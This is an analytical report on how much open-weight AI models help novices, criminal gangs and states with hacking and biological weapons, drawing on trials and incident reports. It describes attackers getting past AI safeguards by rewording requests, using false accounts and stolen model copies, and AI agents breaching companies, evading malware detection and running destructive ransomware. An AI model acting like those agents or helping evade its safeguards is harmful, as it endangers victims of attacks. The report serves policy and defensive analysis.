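The leak could not have happened if these users had run a downloaded model on their own machines. Open weights therefore offer the best-resourced attackers a real benefit that the premise leaves out. But both companies publish model weights, so these users apparently could have run a model themselves and chose a hosted service because it was more convenient.

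Refusals are another reason to want the weights. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries it doesn't serve. Some of the scientists worked with military institutions. Claude's biological safeguards had blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days, and the platform began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

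In another case, a researcher working on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the help was mostly clerical. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. But the cases show that state-linked researchers can use false accounts to get a lot of ordinary help, though not all the help they ask for. An open model as capable as the best closed ones, with its refusals removed, would give them the rest of that help.

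The remaining option is to download a model from another country. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and nothing prevents a foreign ministry or spy agency from doing the same. A state therefore loses little if one American company keeps one model private, but it may still gain a lot from open weights in general, because the substitute is itself an open-weight model.

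### How many states are top-tier?

Russia shows that the answer depends on how "most capable" is defined. The group that stole the drone software appears to be Midnight Blizzard, one of the most skilled hacking teams in the world, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It used Claude for reconnaissance, phishing, malware, break-ins and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. So a state with expert attackers seems to have relied on a foreign company's model, at least for the work Anthropic could see.

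Russia is top-tier if access through false accounts counts as obtaining a near-frontier model. That access may not count, because a company can end it at any time. In that case Russia is like the state in the worked example that had expert hackers but faced a long wait for a substitute, and that state gained more from a release than the gang did. The premise is most likely to hold for the United States, fairly likely to hold for China, and doubtful for every state that has good hackers but no leading AI company.

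Other states fit the definition less closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions cases tied to Iran and Yemen as well as China and Russia. Sanctioned states with modest AI industries belong with the moderately resourced attackers, so they should gain a lot if the claim is right.

States and criminal gangs also overlap. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that governments sometimes direct or influence the criminals they shelter, and that some criminal groups include state hackers working on the side. A release that mainly helps such a gang could also help its government.

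### Who used the NSA's leaked tools?

Powerful attack tools have become free before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to America's National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June NotPetya used it, along with other methods, to destroy data in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. Criminals also used EternalBlue to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency.

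The US and British governments blamed states for the two most destructive uses of the leaked NSA tools, North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. North Korea fits the claim reasonably well, because it had a smaller programme and might not have been able to make such a tool itself. Russia fits badly, because it could write its own exploits and used the leaked one anyway. The best example of a capable state gaining little is a Chinese group that, as the security company Symantec later found, had been using versions of some of the tools since 2016, so the leak gave it little that was new.

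The analogy has limits. EternalBlue was a finished exploit for one flaw. Microsoft had fixed that flaw the month before the leak, so the exploit worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. An open-weight model takes more skill and hardware to use, but no patch will make it useless, and attackers and defenders can both use it to search future software for new flaws.

An open release is also less valuable to attackers than the EternalBlue leak was. They had no way to rent EternalBlue from the NSA, but they can often rent a closed model that is better than the open ones.

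### Does AI make expert hackers better, or only faster?

Even without a substitute, states might gain little if AI does little for people who are already expert. Maschmeyer (2026) argues roughly this in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare. He writes that AI clearly helps attackers, especially weaker ones, with efficiency, which means doing more with less effort. But he says there is little evidence that it improves capable states' effectiveness, which means getting into a system reliably, making it do what the attacker wants and avoiding detection.

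He argues that language models are bad at deception, which attack depends on, but good at detection, which defence depends on. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit, manipulate the system and produce an effect, and the model becomes less useful and more likely to fail with each step. The hardest targets require original tricks, while models tend to reproduce patterns from their training data. An elite team that automates its work may therefore do it worse.

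Maschmeyer sees the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude as support for this view. Most of the roughly 30 attacks failed, nearly all the tools were well-known open-source ones that good defenders can detect, and Claude invented some of its results. He also notes that other researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical details that would let anyone check its account.

The failure rate is limited evidence that the most capable states gain little, because nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have breached in the same time, and because Anthropic shut the operation down. Getting into a few large companies and government agencies with ten to twenty per cent of the usual human effort might be very useful to an intelligence service.

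Evidence from later in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the theory. Apparent Midnight Blizzard operators had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none did. Maschmeyer counts avoiding detection as part of effectiveness, and here the attackers got better at it by working fast. Anthropic describes the resulting advantage over defenders as possible "at least in theory", and doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware succeeded.

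The same report covers a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Changsha that included two undergraduates. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product, confirmed them in its own laboratory, and wrote working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. Maschmeyer's theory allows for AI that is good at finding flaws, but he expects AI to have more trouble with later steps such as writing exploits.

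Yet Anthropic also concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. In its view, the economics had changed, because AI now did much of the labour that used to set well-funded operations apart. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

This evidence is consistent with Maschmeyer's view that the main gain so far is efficiency, but gives little support to the idea that automation makes elite teams worse. AI can now do more than this evidence shows, since none of these hacking operations used the company's stronger Fable or Mythos models. Maschmeyer says his theory could fail if defenders are slow to patch flaws or if a different kind of AI overcomes the limits of language models.

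Something similar may be true in biology. Chan and colleagues expect experts working in their own field to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but not entirely new competence.

Speed can still matter a lot to experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets a state service that completes 200 break-ins a year do 10% more, and lets a gang that completes five do twice as many. The state adds 20 break-ins and the gang adds five, although the gang's relative gain is ten times as large. Open weights would account only for the part of the state's gain that it couldn't get from a closed model or one of its own. That part may be small for China, but it could be most of the gain for Russia if American companies became good at keeping its hackers off their closed models.

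## Do unskilled attackers gain little in hacking?

Novices should gain little from a model if they lack the other skills an attack needs. In hacking, the evidence fitted this idea fairly well until late 2025, but it fits less well now because a model can carry out much of an attack itself instead of only advising the attacker.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice systems, half of them with access to AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them closed.

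None of the participants was supposed to be an expert hacker. RAND sorted them into novices and technical participants, and some of the technical group had a background in security. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. These challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, and participants had eight hours to work on them.

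Most differences between people with and without AI were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect, and this one was too small to show which skill group gained more from AI. Suppose all 157 people attempted the easiest chain, the two skill groups were equally large, and about half of each group finished. Each group would then have about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and the margin of error on each group's gain would be about 22 points. The margin on the 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be about 31 points.

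The speed results point the same way and are just as uncertain. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so if AI let some weaker novices finish slowly instead of failing, the comparison would understate how much it sped up the others.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think the models taught beginners some basics or motivated them to keep going. Such help might increase the number of people who attempt an attack more than it improves anyone's chance of completing one.

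So the trial supports the premise that novices gain little, at least from the chatbots of 2025. It doesn't support the other part of the inverted U, that gains rise with skill. Technical participants also gained little, and there is weak evidence that they gained less than novices. The trial included no professional criminals or state hackers, so it can't show how much attackers at higher skill levels gain.

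It also compared closed models with no AI, so it measured uplift, not the marginal uplift from open weights. Its data on refusals is the closest it comes to measuring the latter. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about a fifth of all the AI users) needed three or more follow-up messages. An open model with its refusals removed would have spared them that trouble, but it's unclear whether any more of them would have finished.

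### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, including those that had defeated nearly all the human participants. Running the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and did little more than step in when a process got stuck.

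A chatbot can suggest a command, but the user has to run it, pick out the part of the output that matters, notice if something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get a better suggestion. A beginner can fail at any of these points, even if the chatbot has the information needed for the whole job. An agent runs the command, reads the output and chooses the next step itself, though the user still has to pick a goal and give it access to the right tools.

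Retrying failed steps can make a long attack much more likely to succeed, even without a similar increase in skill at each step. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a beginner using a chatbot gets through each one 80% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose an agent is no better at any single attempt, but notices each failure and tries every step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, it gets through each step 99.2% of the time and finishes the attack 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may keep failing in the same way.

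Hacking also suits agents because they can often tell from the target's response whether they have succeeded, without asking the user. For example, a password works or it doesn't, and a program runs or returns an error. That leaves less for the user to judge, and workers often lose out from AI when they have to judge its advice themselves, as the weaker business owners in Kenya did.

This weakens the complementary-skills premise, because novices mainly lacked technical expertise. If an agent can finish a job alone, everyone who uses it gets the same result, so the people who could do least beforehand gain most. On RAND's harder chains, both groups started close to zero, so both would gain about the same. In either case, the gain would not rise with skill, and if agents are more useful to novices, the peak of the curve could shift to them.

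However, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code themselves rather than testing it with novices, and they acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install. The follow-up also introduced both newer models and an agent, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

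The practice systems were also much easier targets than many real ones, because they had known weaknesses and nobody was defending them. A real company might notice the intruder, cut off the connection and call the police. The challenges didn't test whether a novice could avoid detection, sell stolen data or collect a ransom without getting caught. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are close to losing their value, and want future ones to include active defenders.

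The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on longer simulated attacks, though it did not measure how much the models help human novices. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used while working added roughly the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau.

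If that holds for real attacks, an attacker with more money can get further with the same model. Novices could then gain most against easy targets, where $20 is enough, and gangs could gain most against hard ones. The inverted U might therefore hold for attacks on a bank but not for attacks on a small business that hasn't updated its software for years.

### Two attacks by apparent amateurs

In a 2026 case, a novice used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion and gave the attacker's files to the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions that together documented the break-ins.

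The attacker mostly gave vague instructions and left Claude to do the research, write the code and collect the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. He was careless about his own security. He asked Claude to help with his CV on the same server, which gave the researchers his full name and location, and he later revealed his home internet address.

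For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. The agents raised most of their objections when the attacker asked about making money, but they eventually gave him a list of options. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, though he could have sold something elsewhere.

The complementary-skills premise seems to fail at one stage here and hold at another. An agent could get him into companies' systems, but it didn't make him a competent criminal. Still, 14 companies were breached, and whether he profited may matter little to them.

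We can't tell from this case how often novices succeed. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many companies he tried to break into, and an amateur who broke into none probably wouldn't make the news. The case also came to light because he was careless. A more skilled attacker who kept the agent on a private machine would have left no logs for OALABS to find.

The second case is a ransomware attack in late June 2026 by an unidentified attacker whom the security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case in which an AI agent ran a complete extortion operation. The agent broke into one server, used it to reach a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. When one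 step failed, the agent worked out the cause and had a fix ready 31 seconds later.

The attack was destructive, but it was a poor way to make money. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never stored it or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from memory or the attacker controlled it. According to the agent's code, the stolen data had been backed up, but Sysdig found no proof of this.

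The agent could see that the step had failed, and it repaired it in 31 seconds. Losing the key produced no error, so only someone thinking about how to collect a ransom would have noticed. Agents may therefore replace technical skill sooner than they replace knowledge of the criminal business.

Security experts disagree about how much the agent did alone. Clark says the model drove the operation from end to end. But in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he also says that a person set up the servers, chose the victim and pointed the agent at it. The agent also had a database administrator's password that it hadn't found during the attack, so someone probably got it earlier. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks that the mistakes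 point to an unskilled operator and that reports have given the model too much credit.

If Walton is right about the operator, an amateur who could not run an extortion scheme properly still destroyed a company's data. That would count against the premise that unskilled attackers gain little, although Walton offers the case as a reason for calm. Clark writes that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, and that the agent relied partly on weaknesses that had been public for years. The attack might have failed against a well-maintained system.

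How much novices gain depends partly on what they want. Someone who wants money from ransomware has to negotiate, launder payments and provide a working decryption key. Without one, future victims will have no reason to pay. Hacktivists and vandals don't have to do any of this, so a model that can break into neglected systems and delete data may already give them most of what they want.

### What skilled and unskilled attackers ask for

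Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

That is a small difference between amateurs and experts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a longer report on the same data, that five years ago 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. They also gave each account a risk score, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. When they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score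 was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score.

Neither figure shows that novices did as well as experts. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do, but a user can try 16 techniques and fail at all of them. Anthropic also points out that the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations got the maximum risk score, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users.

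Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users differed in which stages of an attack they used AI for. Most users had it help them prepare for an attack, and about two thirds had it write malware. Only 54 of the 832 users used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Over the year, more low- and mid-skilled users began to use Claude inside networks as well as for preparation. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Better detection may explain some of this increase. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how attackers in general have changed.

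Skilled attackers still get more from the same model because they have the expertise to build software around it that lets it link the stages of an attack with little human help. According to Anthropic, this software is the most lasting difference between high-risk attackers and the rest. But a novice doesn't need to build it if somebody else makes it available.

### Britain's estimates for each class of attacker

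If the benefits of open-weight models follow an inverted U, unskilled attackers gain less than moderately resourced ones. NCSC's 2024 forecast fits that pattern at only one stage of an attack, moving through a network, where NCSC expected no uplift for less-skilled attackers and minimal uplift for everyone else.

NCSC's ratings for malware don't fit well with its explanation. It wrote that malware work would continue to rely on human expertise, so any limited uplift would probably go to attackers who were already capable. Yet it rated the uplift as moderate, from a low base, for less-skilled attackers and only minimal for organised crime groups. This may be because NCSC also expected capable groups to supply novices with AI tools, which would let novices benefit without doing the difficult work.

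NCSC thought expertise, equipment, time and money were crucial for the more advanced uses of AI, which is close to the complementary-skills premise. It also saw a realistic possibility that these would matter less as more sophisticated models spread, and that now seems to be happening. The increase in low- and mid-skilled users working inside networks, together with the OALABS case, suggests that the "no uplift" assessment for novices at that stage is out of date.

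In its May 2025 update, the NCSC did not rate each class separately, but it still expected novices to improve from a low base, mainly at opportunistic information-gathering and disruption. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The JadePuffer attack doesn't contradict this, since a person set it up and its methods weren't advanced. But a novice can do a lot of damage with attacks that the NCSC wouldn't call advanced.

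*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026, NCSC had seen a noticeable increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC blamed the spread of ready-made software that turns a model into a hacking agent, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software was made for security testers, but the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, the best-known example.

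Software like this offers novices some of what Anthropic's most dangerous users had to build for themselves. NCSC found that it worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from its failures and cost little to run. It was also noisy, so defenders could easily detect it. It exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. It doesn't say how that increase divides between novices, gangs and states. Professional attackers can use extra speed on every job, while novices benefit more from a model that can do something they couldn't do at all. Both can happen together, so a rise in the number of attacks can't show which attackers gain most.

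### Did the novices need open weights?

Most of this evidence comes from closed models. RAND used them in both studies, and all the accounts in Anthropic's sample used Claude. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, identifies the models in the OALABS case as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are also closed. Sysdig has not named the model behind the JadePuffer attack. The agent searched the victim's systems for keys to several companies' models, but that doesn't show which model ran the attack. Of the incident reports cited here, only NCSC's clearly mentions open models, and it gives no figure for how many attacks used them.

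The OALABS attacker had little need for an open model. He used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and had archives of other stolen copies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, and he got past most of them by rewording his requests. In the formula from the worked example, he already had an adequate substitute, so releasing an equally good open model would have added little for him. Commey's assumption that opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability is wrong in this case.

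Other attackers seem to have made a similar choice. The security group Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs included hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models. But the logs came from applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so hackers running open models privately would be much less likely to appear in them.

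Walton says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable technical expertise and computing power to run, a reason that doesn't depend on these logs. An agent may let novices attack without knowing much about hacking, but they would still have to know enough about AI to run an open model. That would keep the marginal uplift for novices low even if their total uplift were high.

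This barrier may not last. Uren thinks the OALABS attacker could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open model he could run himself. Nobody has shown this by repeating the attacks, and Uren says open models can't yet run fully automated campaigns on request. In an independent evaluation that Uren cites, Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released roughly two months after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did about as well as they did on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A closed model's advantage in finding new flaws may not matter to an attacker who only wants to exploit old ones in neglected systems.

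In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay on his blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill and that AI is widening the gap. He compares open models to the ready-made programs used by "script kiddies", a mocking name for people who attack computers with tools they don't understand, and he expects people to pass the models around in the same way, without safeguards. He also worries that people who acquire an ability without years of training will not pick up the professional norms that usually come with that training.

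Schneier adds that every model performs better when a skilled attacker uses it, but this doesn't show that skilled attackers gain more from the models than unskilled ones do.

How much novices gain from open weights will also depend on how well companies protect closed models. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware, and sends riskier security work through a programme that verifies defenders. OALABS warns that broad refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to older or less restrictive models. If stricter safeguards keep novices from using the best closed models, an open model packaged with a working hacking agent will be much more useful to them than it was to the man who could steal a copy of Claude.

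## Do unskilled attackers gain little in building biological or chemical weapons?

The premise that novices gain little should hold best for biological and chemical weapons. An AI agent can carry out much of a hacking attack itself because the work takes place on computers. A chatbot can explain how to make and use a biological or chemical weapon, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, do the work by hand without attracting attention, and find a way to spread the result.

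Part of the difficulty is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to recognise by eye that a flask of cells is unhealthy. Feedback is also slower than in hacking, because a laboratory mistake may only show up days later, when a beginner has no idea which step went wrong.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The usual historical example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, Aum had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's brightest. Its 1995 sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The sect also tried to make biological weapons, but none of those attempts is known to have killed anyone.

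Aum had money, trained staff and an organisation, so it was at least a moderately resourced attacker. Its failures suggest that a lone beginner would do even worse, but they also raise doubt about how much moderately resourced attackers would gain from open-weight models, because Aum's resources weren't enough.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by contrast, describes Aum as having limited expertise and argues that a similar group with AI could do far more damage, because a model could guide it through design, materials and dispersal. Both accounts of Aum's expertise can be true, since a good scientist may know very little about weapons.

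A model could have corrected some of Aum's errors. In one biological attack, for example, the sect released a harmless variety of a microbe, and better advice might have revealed the mistake. But a model could not have run the sect's chemical plant or hidden it from the neighbours. It also would not have given Aum more time to make the sarin for the Tokyo attack, which the sect rushed because it expected a police raid.

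If Aum mainly lacked knowledge, a model would help groups like it a great deal, and the inverted U would have a high peak. If its main problems were production and secrecy, a model would help nobody very much, and the curve would be low everywhere. We can't tell which is right from a single case that predates language models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of whether models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. In the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,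 and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether they could complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

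Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few completions, the trial can't show whether models hinder people or help them quite a lot. If the true success rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the interval for people with models runs from about 1.6% to 17%, so models are unlikely to triple the success rate but could double it.

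Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

On one task, growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

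In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because it was unplanned, this analysis deserves less weight than the main test. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory. With more time, the model group's lead might have led to more completed tasks, and a real attacker could take longer.

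Tacit knowledge explains less of this than expected. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and models seemed to help more with it than with the other tasks. People with models struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid these errors.

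Some signs suggest that tacit knowledge did matter. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with models also became less convinced between weeks two and eight that the models were helping. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, so many may not have known how to use a model well.

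Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, keep the work secret or join the tasks into one continuous process. The completion rates therefore probably overstate what a novice could do alone. But Hong and colleagues barred participants from asking anyone for help or studying at home, and a determined attacker could do both.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, also tested people with no experience in a biology laboratory. It distinguishes gains in knowledge from "real uplift", meaning gains in what people can carry out. The pilot found no significant difference, but with ten participants it could have detected only a very large effect.

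### Better answers on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains for novices on work done entirely on computers, using models from about the same time. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer design and coding problems. The tasks came from eight sets of biology tests, and some allowed up to 13 hours. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models.

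With models, novices' average accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to 17%. The study's headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On one test, about human pathogens, the average score rose about fourfold, from 10% to 41%.

Experts who could use the internet but not AI also took four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

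The models usually did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so many novices were apparently rejecting good answers.

On one long virology problem, the models made no clear difference: participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone was given the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' value may lie in finding and explaining published work, and someone trained in the field might need less of that help. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions.

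Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise, but nobody in the study did any laboratory work, so it couldn't test the claim about tacit knowledge.

### How both results can hold

The laboratory trial included OpenAI's o3. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet access to o3 and the other models didn't noticeably increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks.

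Making a weapon takes both a workable plan and the ability to carry it out, and models seem to help much more with the plan. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of having a workable plan from 5% to 17%, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 5%. The novice's overall chance of success rises from 0.25% to 0.85%. If the model raises a trained team's chance of having a workable plan from 50% to 70%, and the chance of carrying it out stays at 40%, the team's overall chance rises from 20% to 28%.

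The team's chance rises by 8 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.6, even though the novice's chance more than triples and the team's grows by two fifths. These illustrative figures show why moderately resourced attackers could gain the most even if novices improve most on written tests, because a better plan helps more when people can carry it out.

The team's gain depends on how much help it still needs. If its chance of having a workable plan were already 95%, even a perfect model could add only two percentage points. That is roughly why a state with an established weapons programme might gain little.

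A low success rate is also less reassuring for biological weapons than for chemical ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that biological agents can reproduce, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. If thousands of novices tried, a rise in the success rate from 0.25% to 0.85% could matter a great deal, even though each would still almost certainly fail.

### Has anyone tested trained people?

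Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists, alone or in teams, with and without an AI model. Trials have therefore not measured how much models help moderately resourced attackers with the practical side of weapons work.

Hong and colleagues suspect that experts would benefit more from models because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. In their trial, earlier experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much the models helped people grow cells, but that comparison was only between complete beginners and near-beginners.

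In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 in a planning exercise with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Chan and colleagues describe the overall gain in accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. This fits the idea that gains rise with skill, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 is now far behind current models.

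Chan and colleagues also cite a RAND exercise from the same period in which small teams planned biological attacks. Access to a model did not significantly change how viable the plans were. The exercise is the closest anyone has come to testing an organised group, but the teams only had to write a plan.

Anthropic ran newer trials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a virus that is difficult to make, based on a method that was already public. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

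Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors when it worked as an agent without a biologist. On this evidence, a doctorate in biology added nothing to the model's performance, and a novice who let the agent work alone could have got an equally good procedure. That counts against the idea that gains rise with skill, at least on paper. But the average comes from only five runs, and a procedure with four critical errors is more useful to someone who can find and fix them.

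Results on the Virology Capabilities Test support the same conclusion. Mythos Preview scored 57%, which is 52 percentage points higher than the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study and 35 points higher than the experts. Anyone who copied the model's answers would get the same score. As models get better at written questions, people who start with the least knowledge have the most to gain on these tests.

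Specialist knowledge still made a difference in Anthropic's other exercises. Ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Of more than a dozen specialists in virology and related fields, most could work with the model towards a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, though filling those gaps took substantial outside expertise.

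The median specialist rated the model's help at 2 on a 0-to-4 scale, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several said it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. If so, a novice could find a model very helpful while following a plan that can't work.

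There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic asked two specialists to test the model, and their impressions were similar to the biologists'. No one seems to have run a similar laboratory trial for chemical weapons, so the argument that novices gain little there is based mostly on Aum's experience and the general difficulty of the work.

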